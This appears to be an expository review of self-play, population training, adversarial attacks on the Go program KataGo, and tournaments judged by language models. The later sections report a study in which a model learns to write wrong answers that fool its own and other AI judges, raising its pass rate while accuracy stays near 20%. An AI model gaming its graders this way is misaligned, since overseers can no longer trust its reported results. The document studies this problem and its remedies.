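In a purely cyclic game, each player v's payoff φ(v, w) averages to zero over all opponents w. Any player's wins against some opponents are then balanced by losses to others, and no player is better overall. Every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is provably the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A single rating such as Elo can express only the transitive part.

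Their remedy is to train against a population instead of a single opponent. The method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps every agent it has produced. It measures how each agent does against each of the others and uses the results to compute a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no agent in the population beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors the mixture is one third of each. PSRO then trains a new agent to beat the mixture, adds it to the population and repeats the process. An agent that can only beat rock gains nothing against an even mixture of all three, so agents can no longer improve their results by cycling through the same strategies.

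Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a variant in which each agent in the mixture trains only against the agents it already beats or ties. This keeps the population diverse, because training agents against opponents that beat them would make them more alike. For example, rock trained to survive paper would become more like scissors.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested these methods on two highly non-transitive games. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas, the higher bid takes each area, and whoever takes more areas wins. Bidding 1, 6 and 3 beats 6, 3 and 1, which beats 3, 1 and 6, which in turn beats 1, 6 and 3. In both games, the final agent from self-play did worse than every population, and the variant that builds on strengths did best. However, part of the populations' advantage came from keeping earlier agents. When self-play kept all its old versions as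 a population, it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods in Blotto, though it still came last in the second game.

Blotto is an extreme case, and most games that people enjoy also reward skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a general picture of such games. If all possible strategies are arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top, and the width at each height shows how many strategies of that strength form cycles, the shape resembles a spinning top. There are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but an enormous number of mediocre strategies that beat one another in cycles.

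The middle is enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves as a code to identify itself. Once both sides have identified each other, they follow a prearranged table of who beats whom, and the designated loser throws the game. Players who can exchange n bits before the result is settled can reproduce any table of wins and losses among 2^n strategies, including one long cycle. In Go, they can exchange 1,000 bits by placing stones on half of the board. A learning algorithm searches among strategies like these, even though no sensible person would play them.

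The picture also explains why populations help. Suppose strategies come in layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. A strategy can join the population only if it beats every current member. If the population contains an entire layer, no strategy from that layer can join, because it would have to beat itself, so the next newcomer must come from a higher layer. A population therefore has to be large enough to cover the layer it is stuck in. Near the top, where layers are small, very few opponents would be enough.

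This last part is a hypothesis about real games, not a theorem. Czarnecki and colleagues support it by analyzing nine of them. AlphaGo Zero's training also fits the hypothesis, since Silver and colleagues saw the program improve smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested. By 2020 it was reasonable to think that cycles hardly mattered for superhuman Go programs.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

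KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it learned through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

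The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

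With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting, and in 95.7% of games when the rule against early passing was on. Even when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

Yet the attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. The trick doesn't require superhuman calculation. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

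KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it was back to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old design. None of the defenses held against newly trained attackers:

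| Defense | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| The same, with a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. For example, the attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% once the defender searched 4,096 steps. Defending against any one known attack took little compute. But training on one version of the ring attack gave little protection against slightly different rings, which human players easily recognize as the same trick.

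The scoring was correct in all these games, so the fault lay in the choice of opponents. Copies of KataGo don't play the ring attack, so self-play never penalized KataGo for misreading rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that facing only one opponent, which is equally strong and chooses moves the same way, discourages exploration. They suggest population methods such as PSRO as a possible fix but didn't test any.

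A win rate therefore measures strength only against the kind of opponent that produced it. This undermines premise 4, that winning more often means being better at what we want, even in games, where the premise looked safest. A defender of competition can reply that it took a competitor to find the flaw. Players had studied the game with KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness. That is a good reason to train against opponents built to find faults, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a model needs only copies of itself as opponents.

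### Language models that play games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, found that practicing games can improve language models at more than games, which suggests that self-play is less narrow than Sutskever now thinks. They trained models on tic-tac-toe, a trading game called Simple Negotiation, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards, then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science.

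One model plays both sides. On each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move. The game software assigns rewards for the whole game, with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a draw.

The two sides in a game may not have equal chances. Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, so a win by the first player is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player averages +0.4, a win for that player counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, training became unstable and the models wrote down moves with almost no reasoning.

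The table shows average scores on the eight benchmarks. The middle column is for models that learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, instead of by self-play.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
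| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Large gains came only in the base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or reason at length. The Llama model, which already followed instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, already trained to reason, gained 1.4. Training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games. A game with three cards can't contain much mathematics, so self-play probably brought out reasoning that the base models could already do in part. Training against an opponent that moved at random didn't help, so the gains didn't come just from practicing the format.

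Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to an opponent that keeps improving. A model that always played against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning 0% of games to 62.5%, but gained less on the benchmarks than the self-play model, which won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent's habits. They may be right, but the games still provided a training signal, since p(1 − p) is 0.23 at a win rate of 62.5%, close to its maximum of 0.25. If the fixed opponent was worse for training, the likely reason is what the model learned from playing it, and the Go attacks suggest that this matters for opponents in general.

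The newest follow-up, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had a language model invent new games within fixed templates, so that the model could write the rules of play but not the code that assigns rewards. A second model then programmed each game from the description alone, and the researchers discarded any game whose two versions ever differed on a result. This produced 26 new games and, with the three from SPIRAL, 336 variants.

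Qwen3-4B-Base was first trained to imitate games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. This 2.4-point gain is small, but it may understate what self-play can do alone, because imitation may already have produced some of the same gains. Games were also not clearly better teaching material than ordinary reasoning problems. Imitating the same teacher on SPIRAL's three games gave an average of 60.6, compared with 60.8 for ordinary reasoning problems. Only the larger collection of games, at 62.5, did better.

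SPIRAL and GameSmith are at least real contests. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that most of what researchers call self-play in language models isn't self-play. In a typical system, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them and a verifier checks the answers, and the same model may fill all three roles. The game isn't zero-sum and has no Nash equilibrium. Designers often reward the proposer most when the solver succeeds half the time, which is where p(1 − p) peaks if p is the solver's success rate, so the proposer isn't trying to beat the solver.

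On this view, the model produces synthetic data by writing its own exercises and feedback. Whether it improves depends on how much it can still learn from them. Tasks that are too easy contain nothing new, and those that are too hard are just noise to the model. In coding experiments by Liu, Qi and colleagues, the amount of learnable information varied widely between rounds. They conclude that such systems need outside information to keep improving. This also fits most of GameSmith's improvement, since 17 of the 19.4 points came from imitating a larger model's recorded games.

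## Comparing outputs when a judge decides

No rules determine which of two travel plans or research reports is better, so a judge has to decide, usually a large language model working from a list of criteria. Several groups now train models on these verdicts, mostly by holding tournaments among a model's own answers. The opponents then improve along with the model, unlike the stored opponents Zhao and colleagues used. Outside games, these experiments come closest to testing premise 2 (single scores stop separating outputs that exceed the grader's competence) and premise 3 (comparison with an improving opponent keeps separating them).

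### Why single scores bunch together

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips and write research reports with search tools. As such a model improves, its answers to the same request become more alike, and a judge that scores each answer separately gives nearly all of them a mark between, say, 0.8 and 0.9. When the researchers had the judge score the same answers repeatedly, its marks for one answer varied at random about as much as its marks for different answers varied.

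GRPO amplifies this noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. Scores of 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 give the same advantages as the 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the earlier example, because the gaps between scores and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large. If the judge's marks vary by 0.03 from one reading to the next, the order of those four answers is largely chance, yet training pushes on them as hard as if the differences were large and certain. This can do more harm than a tie, which teaches the model nothing, because the model is trained on random differences.

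In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained open research agents with a judge that marked each criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half the time, the total was close to the maximum. They suspect that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare a report with. When they had it compare the model's reports with a stronger model's, it preferred the stronger model's nearly every time.

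So the judge could detect that the reports fell short, even though its single scores didn't show it. This supports premise 2's prediction that single scores stop discriminating, but not its explanation. The single scores failed because the scale was too loose, not because the outputs had passed the judge's competence. Comparison helped because the judge could still detect the differences. The same probably holds for *ArenaRL*, where the judge was Qwen3-Max, a much stronger model than the one in training. Success in such experiments is a good reason to use comparison, but it is weak evidence about whether comparison works for outputs beyond the judge's competence.

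### A knockout tournament among answers

Zhang and colleagues replace the scores with a tournament. For each request, training goes through four steps.

1. The model makes N attempts, 16 in the main travel experiment. For one of them, the anchor, it always picks the most probable next token. The others involve some randomness, so that they explore different approaches.
2. The judge compares the anchor with every other attempt. It reads the request, the criteria and both attempts, including the reasoning and the tool calls, and gives each attempt a score. It then repeats the comparison with the attempts in the opposite order, and the program adds up the scores. The results determine the seeding.
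3. The attempts play a knockout, in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second-last, and so on. Without seeding, two excellent attempts could meet in the first round, and the loser would rank far too low.
4. The attempts are ranked by how far they got, with average scores separating those that went out in the same round. The best one gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. GRPO's formula turns these rewards into advantages.

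Seeding takes N − 1 comparisons and the knockout takes another N − 1, for a total of 2N − 2. A round robin, in which every attempt is compared with every other, takes N(N − 1)/2. For 16 attempts, that is 30 comparisons instead of 120, and each comparison requires two readings by the judge.

The researchers tried several formats with eight attempts per request. They measured how often two judge models preferred the trained model's travel plans to reference plans from strong commercial models.

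| Format | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Anchor against each other attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout nearly matched the round robin with half as many comparisons. With 16 attempts, its win rate rose to 41.8%, while GRPO with single scores stayed at 16.4%, the model's win rate before reinforcement learning. Among completed research reports, the tournament-trained model won 64.3% of comparisons and the GRPO model won 25.2%. The GRPO model completed only 17% of its reports, compared with 99% for the tournament-trained model. The tournament-trained model also led on three writing benchmarks, by 80.3 to 73.6.

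These gaps probably overstate the benefit of comparison, because the judge that scored answers singly saw only the final answer, while the tournament judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls. Seeing a failed search, for example, helps a judge whether it is scoring answers or comparing them. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges in the final evaluation. The researchers checked the evaluation against human verdicts and found 73.9% agreement. That makes it unlikely that the model learned only Qwen3-Max's preferences, but the evaluation could still contain many errors.

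Unlike single scores, a ranking also produces the same rewards, evenly spaced from 1 to 0, whether the attempts differ enormously or not at all. Adding a tie option may not help much, because judges rarely use it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four judge models pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same mark in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them one at a time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. Some of the extra signal from comparison may therefore reflect differences that don't exist.

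One way to limit this risk is to compare outputs only when nothing better is available. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept a checker as the main grader for mathematics and code, and used a judge only when every answer in a group had passed or every answer had failed. The judge compares the written reasoning in each new solution with that in the best, median and worst solutions so far. Raw win rates would be misleading because it is easier to beat the worst solution than the best, so *Reasoning Arena* fits Bradley-Terry strengths instead.

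This method beat ordinary RLVR by 7.6% on average in mathematics and coding, and cut the computing power needed to generate answers by nearly half. So the judge's verdicts must have contained real information about answers that the checker couldn't tell apart. When every answer in a group is wrong, though, the method rewards the one that looks soundest to the judge, and nothing confirms that the judge is right.

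### How much depends on the settings

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, show in more detail how reliable such gains are. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote eight reports for each question. A program shuffled the reports into groups of two or four, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, picked the better half of each group. The winners each earned a point and went on to the next round. The program ran the tournament between one and eight times, reshuffling the reports each time, then rescaled the total points so that the report with the most got 1 and the report with the fewest got 0.

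The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks, after two epochs (full passes through the training data).

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score per report | 32.14 |
| GRPO, a score for each criterion | 41.20 |
| Win rate against all other reports | 50.57 |
| GDPO, a score for each criterion | 50.71 |
| Tournament, worst of ten settings | 46.04 |
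| Tournament, average of ten settings | 51.81 |
| Tournament, best of ten settings | 55.09 |

The best tournament beats the win-rate method by 4.5 points and GRPO with absolute rubric scores by almost 14. GDPO also scores each report by itself, but it combines the scores differently, normalizing each criterion separately. This change alone closed about two thirds of the gap between GRPO and the best tournament, so some of GRPO's disadvantage comes from how it combines the scores, not from scoring each report by itself.

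The choice of tournament mattered as much as the choice between comparing and scoring. Four of the ten tournament settings scored below GDPO. Tournaments in groups of four, repeated eight times, rose from 41.17 after the first epoch to 55.09 after the second, while paired tournaments repeated three times fell from 52.28 to 47.81. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so we can't tell how much of this was chance. Comparing the best of ten tournaments with a single run of GDPO also favors the tournaments. Their average lead of about one point is the fairer comparison, and it is too small to show which method is better.

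The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the scores in the table. To see whether the models had merely adapted to it, the researchers had a different judge, Qwen3-30B, rescore the models from the end of the first epoch. Every tournament they retested still scored higher than the best alternative, with 38.6 to 43.1 against 35.5. This is good evidence of a real advantage early in training, but it doesn't cover the second epoch, by which time GDPO had gained ten points. GRPO with a score for each criterion had been slightly ahead of GDPO under the training judge, but it trailed by 24.2 to 33.5 under the new one.

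The differences were much smaller on questions from a health benchmark, where the best tournament scored 52.5, the win-rate method 51.7 and GRPO 50.6.

Yang and colleagues also warn that researchers can't tell from the tournament reward whether training has converged. Every group's rewards run from 0 to 1 however good the reports are, so the team had to track progress on an outside benchmark. Anyone training a superhuman model this way would also need an outside measure, which would have the same evaluation problem that the tournament was supposed to avoid.

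Comparison is also slow. Training took 89 hours with every pair compared, 68 hours with three paired tournaments, and 11.5 hours with single scores. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, therefore uses comparisons only to train the reward model. During reinforcement learning, that model scores each image separately. Comparing each image with a few others would be faster than comparing all pairs, but an image's reward would then depend on which others it was compared with.

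### When the opponent is too strong

*QUEST* first replaced its inflated single scores with a simple contest against a stronger teacher model's reports. A win earned 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The model lost nearly every time, so almost all the rewards were 0 and gave it little signal to learn from. The same problem occurs in games when an opponent is far too strong or far too weak.

Their final design keeps the comparison but gives credit for losing narrowly. The judge reads the model's report and a reference report together and scores both on each criterion. If the weighted totals are J for the model's report and J_ref for the reference, the result is

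J / (J + J_ref).

A result of 0.5 or more, which means the report is at least as good as the reference, earns the full reward of 1. Below that, the reward falls to 0.75, then 0.5, then 0.25, with each level covering a 0.025 range of results, and anything under 0.425 earns nothing. For example, a report with a total of 0.72 against a reference with 0.80 gets a result of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.80), or about 0.474, which earns 0.5. If the model's next report scores 0.76, the result is 0.487 and the reward rises to 0.75, whereas a win-or-loss verdict would have counted both reports as losses.

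This works well for catching up with the reference, but a report that barely beats the reference gets the same reward from the comparison as one that is far better. A separate part of the reward depends on how many citations another model confirms against the cited pages. Catching up was enough for the researchers' purpose. Their 35-billion-parameter model scored 48.2% on Deep Research Bench, slightly above the 47.0% of OpenAI's research agent.

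Xie and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. It brought no improvement. They suspect that long reports differ in so many ways that a small difference in rubric scores doesn't mean one is better.

### Noise averages out, bias doesn't

A made-up example helps to show what comparison can and can't fix. Suppose that two outputs differ in quality by 2, and that the judge's impression of this difference is off by a random amount with standard deviation s. The judge then picks the better output with probability

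Φ(2/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

| Judge's noise s | Chance of picking the better output | Votes needed, in relative terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 4 |
| 4 | 69% | 27 |
| 20 | 54% | 630 |

The last column uses the standard bound that the number of votes needed for a reliable majority grows as 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance in the middle column. A noisier judge therefore needs more votes, but even the judge with s = 20 will identify the better output if it votes often enough and its errors are independent.

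Now suppose that the worse output has a stylistic advantage b, perhaps because it sounds more confident. The probability of picking the better output becomes

Φ((2 − b)/s),

which falls below one half as soon as b is greater than 2. With b = 3 and s = 4 it is 40%. More votes now make things worse, since a majority of 101 votes would pick the better output only about 2% of the time. Reducing the noise doesn't help either. With s = 1, a single vote is right just 16% of the time.

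Comparing two outputs cancels errors that affect both equally. If a judge is too lenient on a certain prompt, both scores go up and the difference stays the same. But GRPO already removes this kind of error by subtracting the group's average score, so the benefit of comparison has to come from elsewhere. A judge's standard may drift between separate readings, which matters less when it reads both outputs at once. Small differences may also be easier to see side by side than on a coarse scale.

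Judging each pair of outputs in both orders removes the effect of a judge favoring whichever comes first, because each output gets that advantage once. An output whose style the judge prefers still has an advantage in either position.

Zhao and colleagues used the same model of noise to work out when direct comparison is better than scoring each output separately. If single scores have noise σ_abs, the difference between two of them has noise √2·σ_abs, so direct comparison is better when its noise is smaller than that. They tested this with a 14-billion-parameter judge on creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The effective noise was 35.65 for single scores and 7.85 for comparisons, a 4.5-fold reduction.

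Under the formula, that is a modest gain. For texts one point apart, the judge would pick the better one 55% of the time instead of 51%. Even when the texts were four points apart, the widest gap possible, it was right in only 56% of comparisons, though there were just 53 such pairs. Its single scores had almost no relation to the experts' ratings, and although comparison helped, the judge still did only slightly better than chance.

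Comparison can also make bias worse. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the two directly, and about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately. The four judge models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were hardly more resistant.

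A judge that gave every answer the same score would also never switch, so low sensitivity could explain the 9%. Another of their experiments makes that explanation less likely. The judges assessed only whether answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could verify. When the researchers made the faulty answers more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, but single scoring identified the better answer about as often as before.

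In the example's terms, placing two outputs side by side can lower s and raise b at the same time. Which effect matters more depends on the task, and the evidence is mixed. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) tested a judge on adversarial items from the LLMBar benchmark. The judge was right 46.1% of the time when it scored outputs individually and 42.3% when it compared them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Asking it to reason before comparing lowered its accuracy to 29.5%.

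*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a judge is easier to fool with text written to attack it when it scores outputs one at a time than when it compares them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in which training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech quality. It also cites a study on Atari games in which neither approach was consistently better.

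### What to train toward when preferences form cycles

A judge comparing outputs in pairs may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can't happen when each output gets a single score. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent preferences of this kind in 7.6% of samples judged by the larger of two Llama 3 models and 10.8% of those judged by the smaller. Position bias probably causes some of them, since *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the two tend to occur together. But such cycles can also arise when the judge makes no error.

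*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three equally large groups of people. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. No one's preferences are inconsistent, yet across the population B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability two thirds.

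A reward model has to give each answer a single number, so it can't represent this. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, A does best on average. A policy that maximizes the reward then always answers A, although people prefer B to A about two to one. If the first group is slightly larger, the policy always answers B.

Munos and colleagues propose a different goal, which is to find the policy

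π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′. For each candidate policy π, the inner part finds the opponent π′ that does best against it. The outer part picks the candidate whose worst result is least bad. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, the same idea that PSRO uses for populations of game players, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces it to the older notion of a "minimax winner" in voting theory. No opponent beats it more than half the time.

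In the example, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. If the first group shrinks by one percentage point, the shares change only to about 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%, so a small change in the population no longer replaces one answer with another.

Finding this policy is harder than defining it. A model that trains only against its latest version may circle around the equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors. The average of all its past versions does converge under suitable methods, but storing every past version of a large language model is impractical. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current policy and the initial one as the opponent. If m_t is the blend in round t, the next policy is

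π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t)).

An answer y becomes more probable the more often it beats the blend, and η sets the step size. The researchers prove that the latest policy then approaches the equilibrium of a slightly modified game that penalizes drifting from the initial policy. The proof covers an idealized policy that stores a separate probability for every answer, not a neural network.

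Munos and colleagues also tested the idea on text summaries, with a larger model as the judge. A policy trained against a blend of itself and the initial model, with a weight of 0.125 on the initial model, beat one trained by pure self-play 59% of the time and one trained only against the initial model 84% of the time. It also beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time, but the researchers don't claim their method is better, because the baseline learned from a different model of people's preferences.

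*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version, SPPO, in which the opponent is the current policy. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often and the judge prefers the first to the second 90% of the time. Each answer is compared with a copy of itself half the time and wins half of those comparisons, so the first answer wins 70% of all its comparisons and the second wins 30%. With η = 1, the updated policy gives the two answers in the ratio e^0.7 to e^0.3, or about 60 to 40. Repeating this step makes the first answer more and more common. The convergence proof covers only the average of the policies, but the practical method keeps the latest one.

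The judge in that work was PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Training on its verdicts raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. It is rare for the judge to be so much smaller than the model it helps train, and the result suggests that a judge doesn't need to be able to write an answer to help improve it. But the trained model still lost most of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers were well within the range of quality that people and existing models could assess.

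Zhao and colleagues don't look for an equilibrium. Their rule for favoring closely rated opponents picks opponent M with a probability proportional to

exp(−|R_policy − R_M| / T),

where R stands for an Elo rating and a lower temperature T makes the choice more selective. The policy started at 1,350 and its nearest opponent at 1,400. With T = 20 that opponent gets practically all the comparisons at first, with T = 200 about 79%, and with T = 2,000 only 38%.

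The most selective setting, T = 20, produced the highest final rating, 2,400. But by step 900, when the policy was training almost entirely against a single opponent, its win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 had fallen from 50.8% to 43.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a decline in that opponent, but the opponent couldn't have declined if its answers were stored in advance, as they report. The policy had probably learned to produce answers that one judge preferred to one particular set of answers.

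The middle setting, T = 200, avoided the collapse and reached a win rate of 51.2% at step 500. Training against the best fixed opponent also reached 51.2%, so choosing opponents by rating added little to the win rate, though it did somewhat better after correction for length. Training on single scores reached 49.0%, but those scores came from a different reward model, so the two-point difference may not be due to comparing outputs.

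A well-chosen opponent can prevent endless cycling, but it can't correct the judge. The equilibrium is the policy that no other policy can beat under that judge's preferences. Once a model reaches it, no change can raise its win rate above one half, so competition with a fixed judge stops providing a useful signal. The judge's preferences determine where this happens. In the earlier example with b = 3, the equilibrium is to give the worse output every time.

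## When winning comes from persuading the judge

Premise 4 is that winning more often means being better at what we want. In the made-up example above, a judge with a strong enough preference for confident writing would have trained a model to give the worse output every time. The tournaments described so far can't show how often this happens to real models, because in most of them another judge did the final scoring. A proper test needs a task where the right answers are known but hidden from the judge.

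### A 94% pass rate with 20% of answers correct

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran such a test with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in a loop.

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model judges each answer by itself, without seeing the correct one, and accepts or rejects it.
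3. Direct preference optimization, the method that Xie and colleagues also tried, trains the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

A program then checks the model's answers to separate test problems against the known solutions. This check plays no part in training, and the judge has no access to it.

Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge passed on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was this low on easy problems because Zhou had the model reply in a rigid format that left little room for reasoning.

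The judge and the policy were the same model, but the judge becoming more lenient during training doesn't fully explain the result, because the new answers also fooled the original, untrained model more often. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65%. These answers were shorter on average than the ones that had fooled it before, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result either. Zhou also repeated the training with a reward for correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy stayed the same, so the problem came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

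A short formula shows where this kind of judge hacking can do the most damage. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)f − a·m,

which can never be more than 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 percentage points, and training reached 74. When the model could reason at length, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap after training was only 9 points. A model can only pass off wrong answers as right if it has wrong answers to give, so the danger is greatest on problems that it usually fails. Anyone trying to push a model past human level will be training it on many problems like that.

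The effect isn't certain even then. In five runs with a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, three showed the same pattern and two didn't.

### More judges, the same mistakes

Answers tailored to one judge might fail to persuade another. Zhou had other models judge the answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
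|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Llama and Gemma, which come from different companies and were not used in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers. Requiring three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected under independence.

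Using the three judges' unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, from 56% to 85%.

This happens because all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, then so is any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer never counts against it. A policy that learns to make errors look plausible therefore gets past a single judge, a majority vote and a unanimous panel in the same way. Combining judges helps only if some of them rely on something other than plausibility.

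### Having the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring the answer barely helped. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, apparently because reading the answer first influenced its own calculation.

Zhou required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted dropped to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the model's answer throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. When Zhou used those verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

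The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. A wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the same mistake, so the judge can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it reasoned for itself, which limits false acceptances to about 7%. But a correct answer passes only if the judge found it too. If the judge can solve only 5% of the problems that the model gets right, it will reject 95% of the model's correct answers, and most groups of answers will score all zeros, which gives the model nothing to learn from.

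Premise 2 describes this situation, in which the grader can no longer competently judge the outputs. Using a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model relies on answers being easier to check than to find. This remedy gives up that advantage by making the judge solve the problem too. It also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or research plans.

Zhou found this limit in a coding experiment without any training, where the judge chose among 16 programs for each problem. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap between its approval of the programs and their real pass rate fell from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

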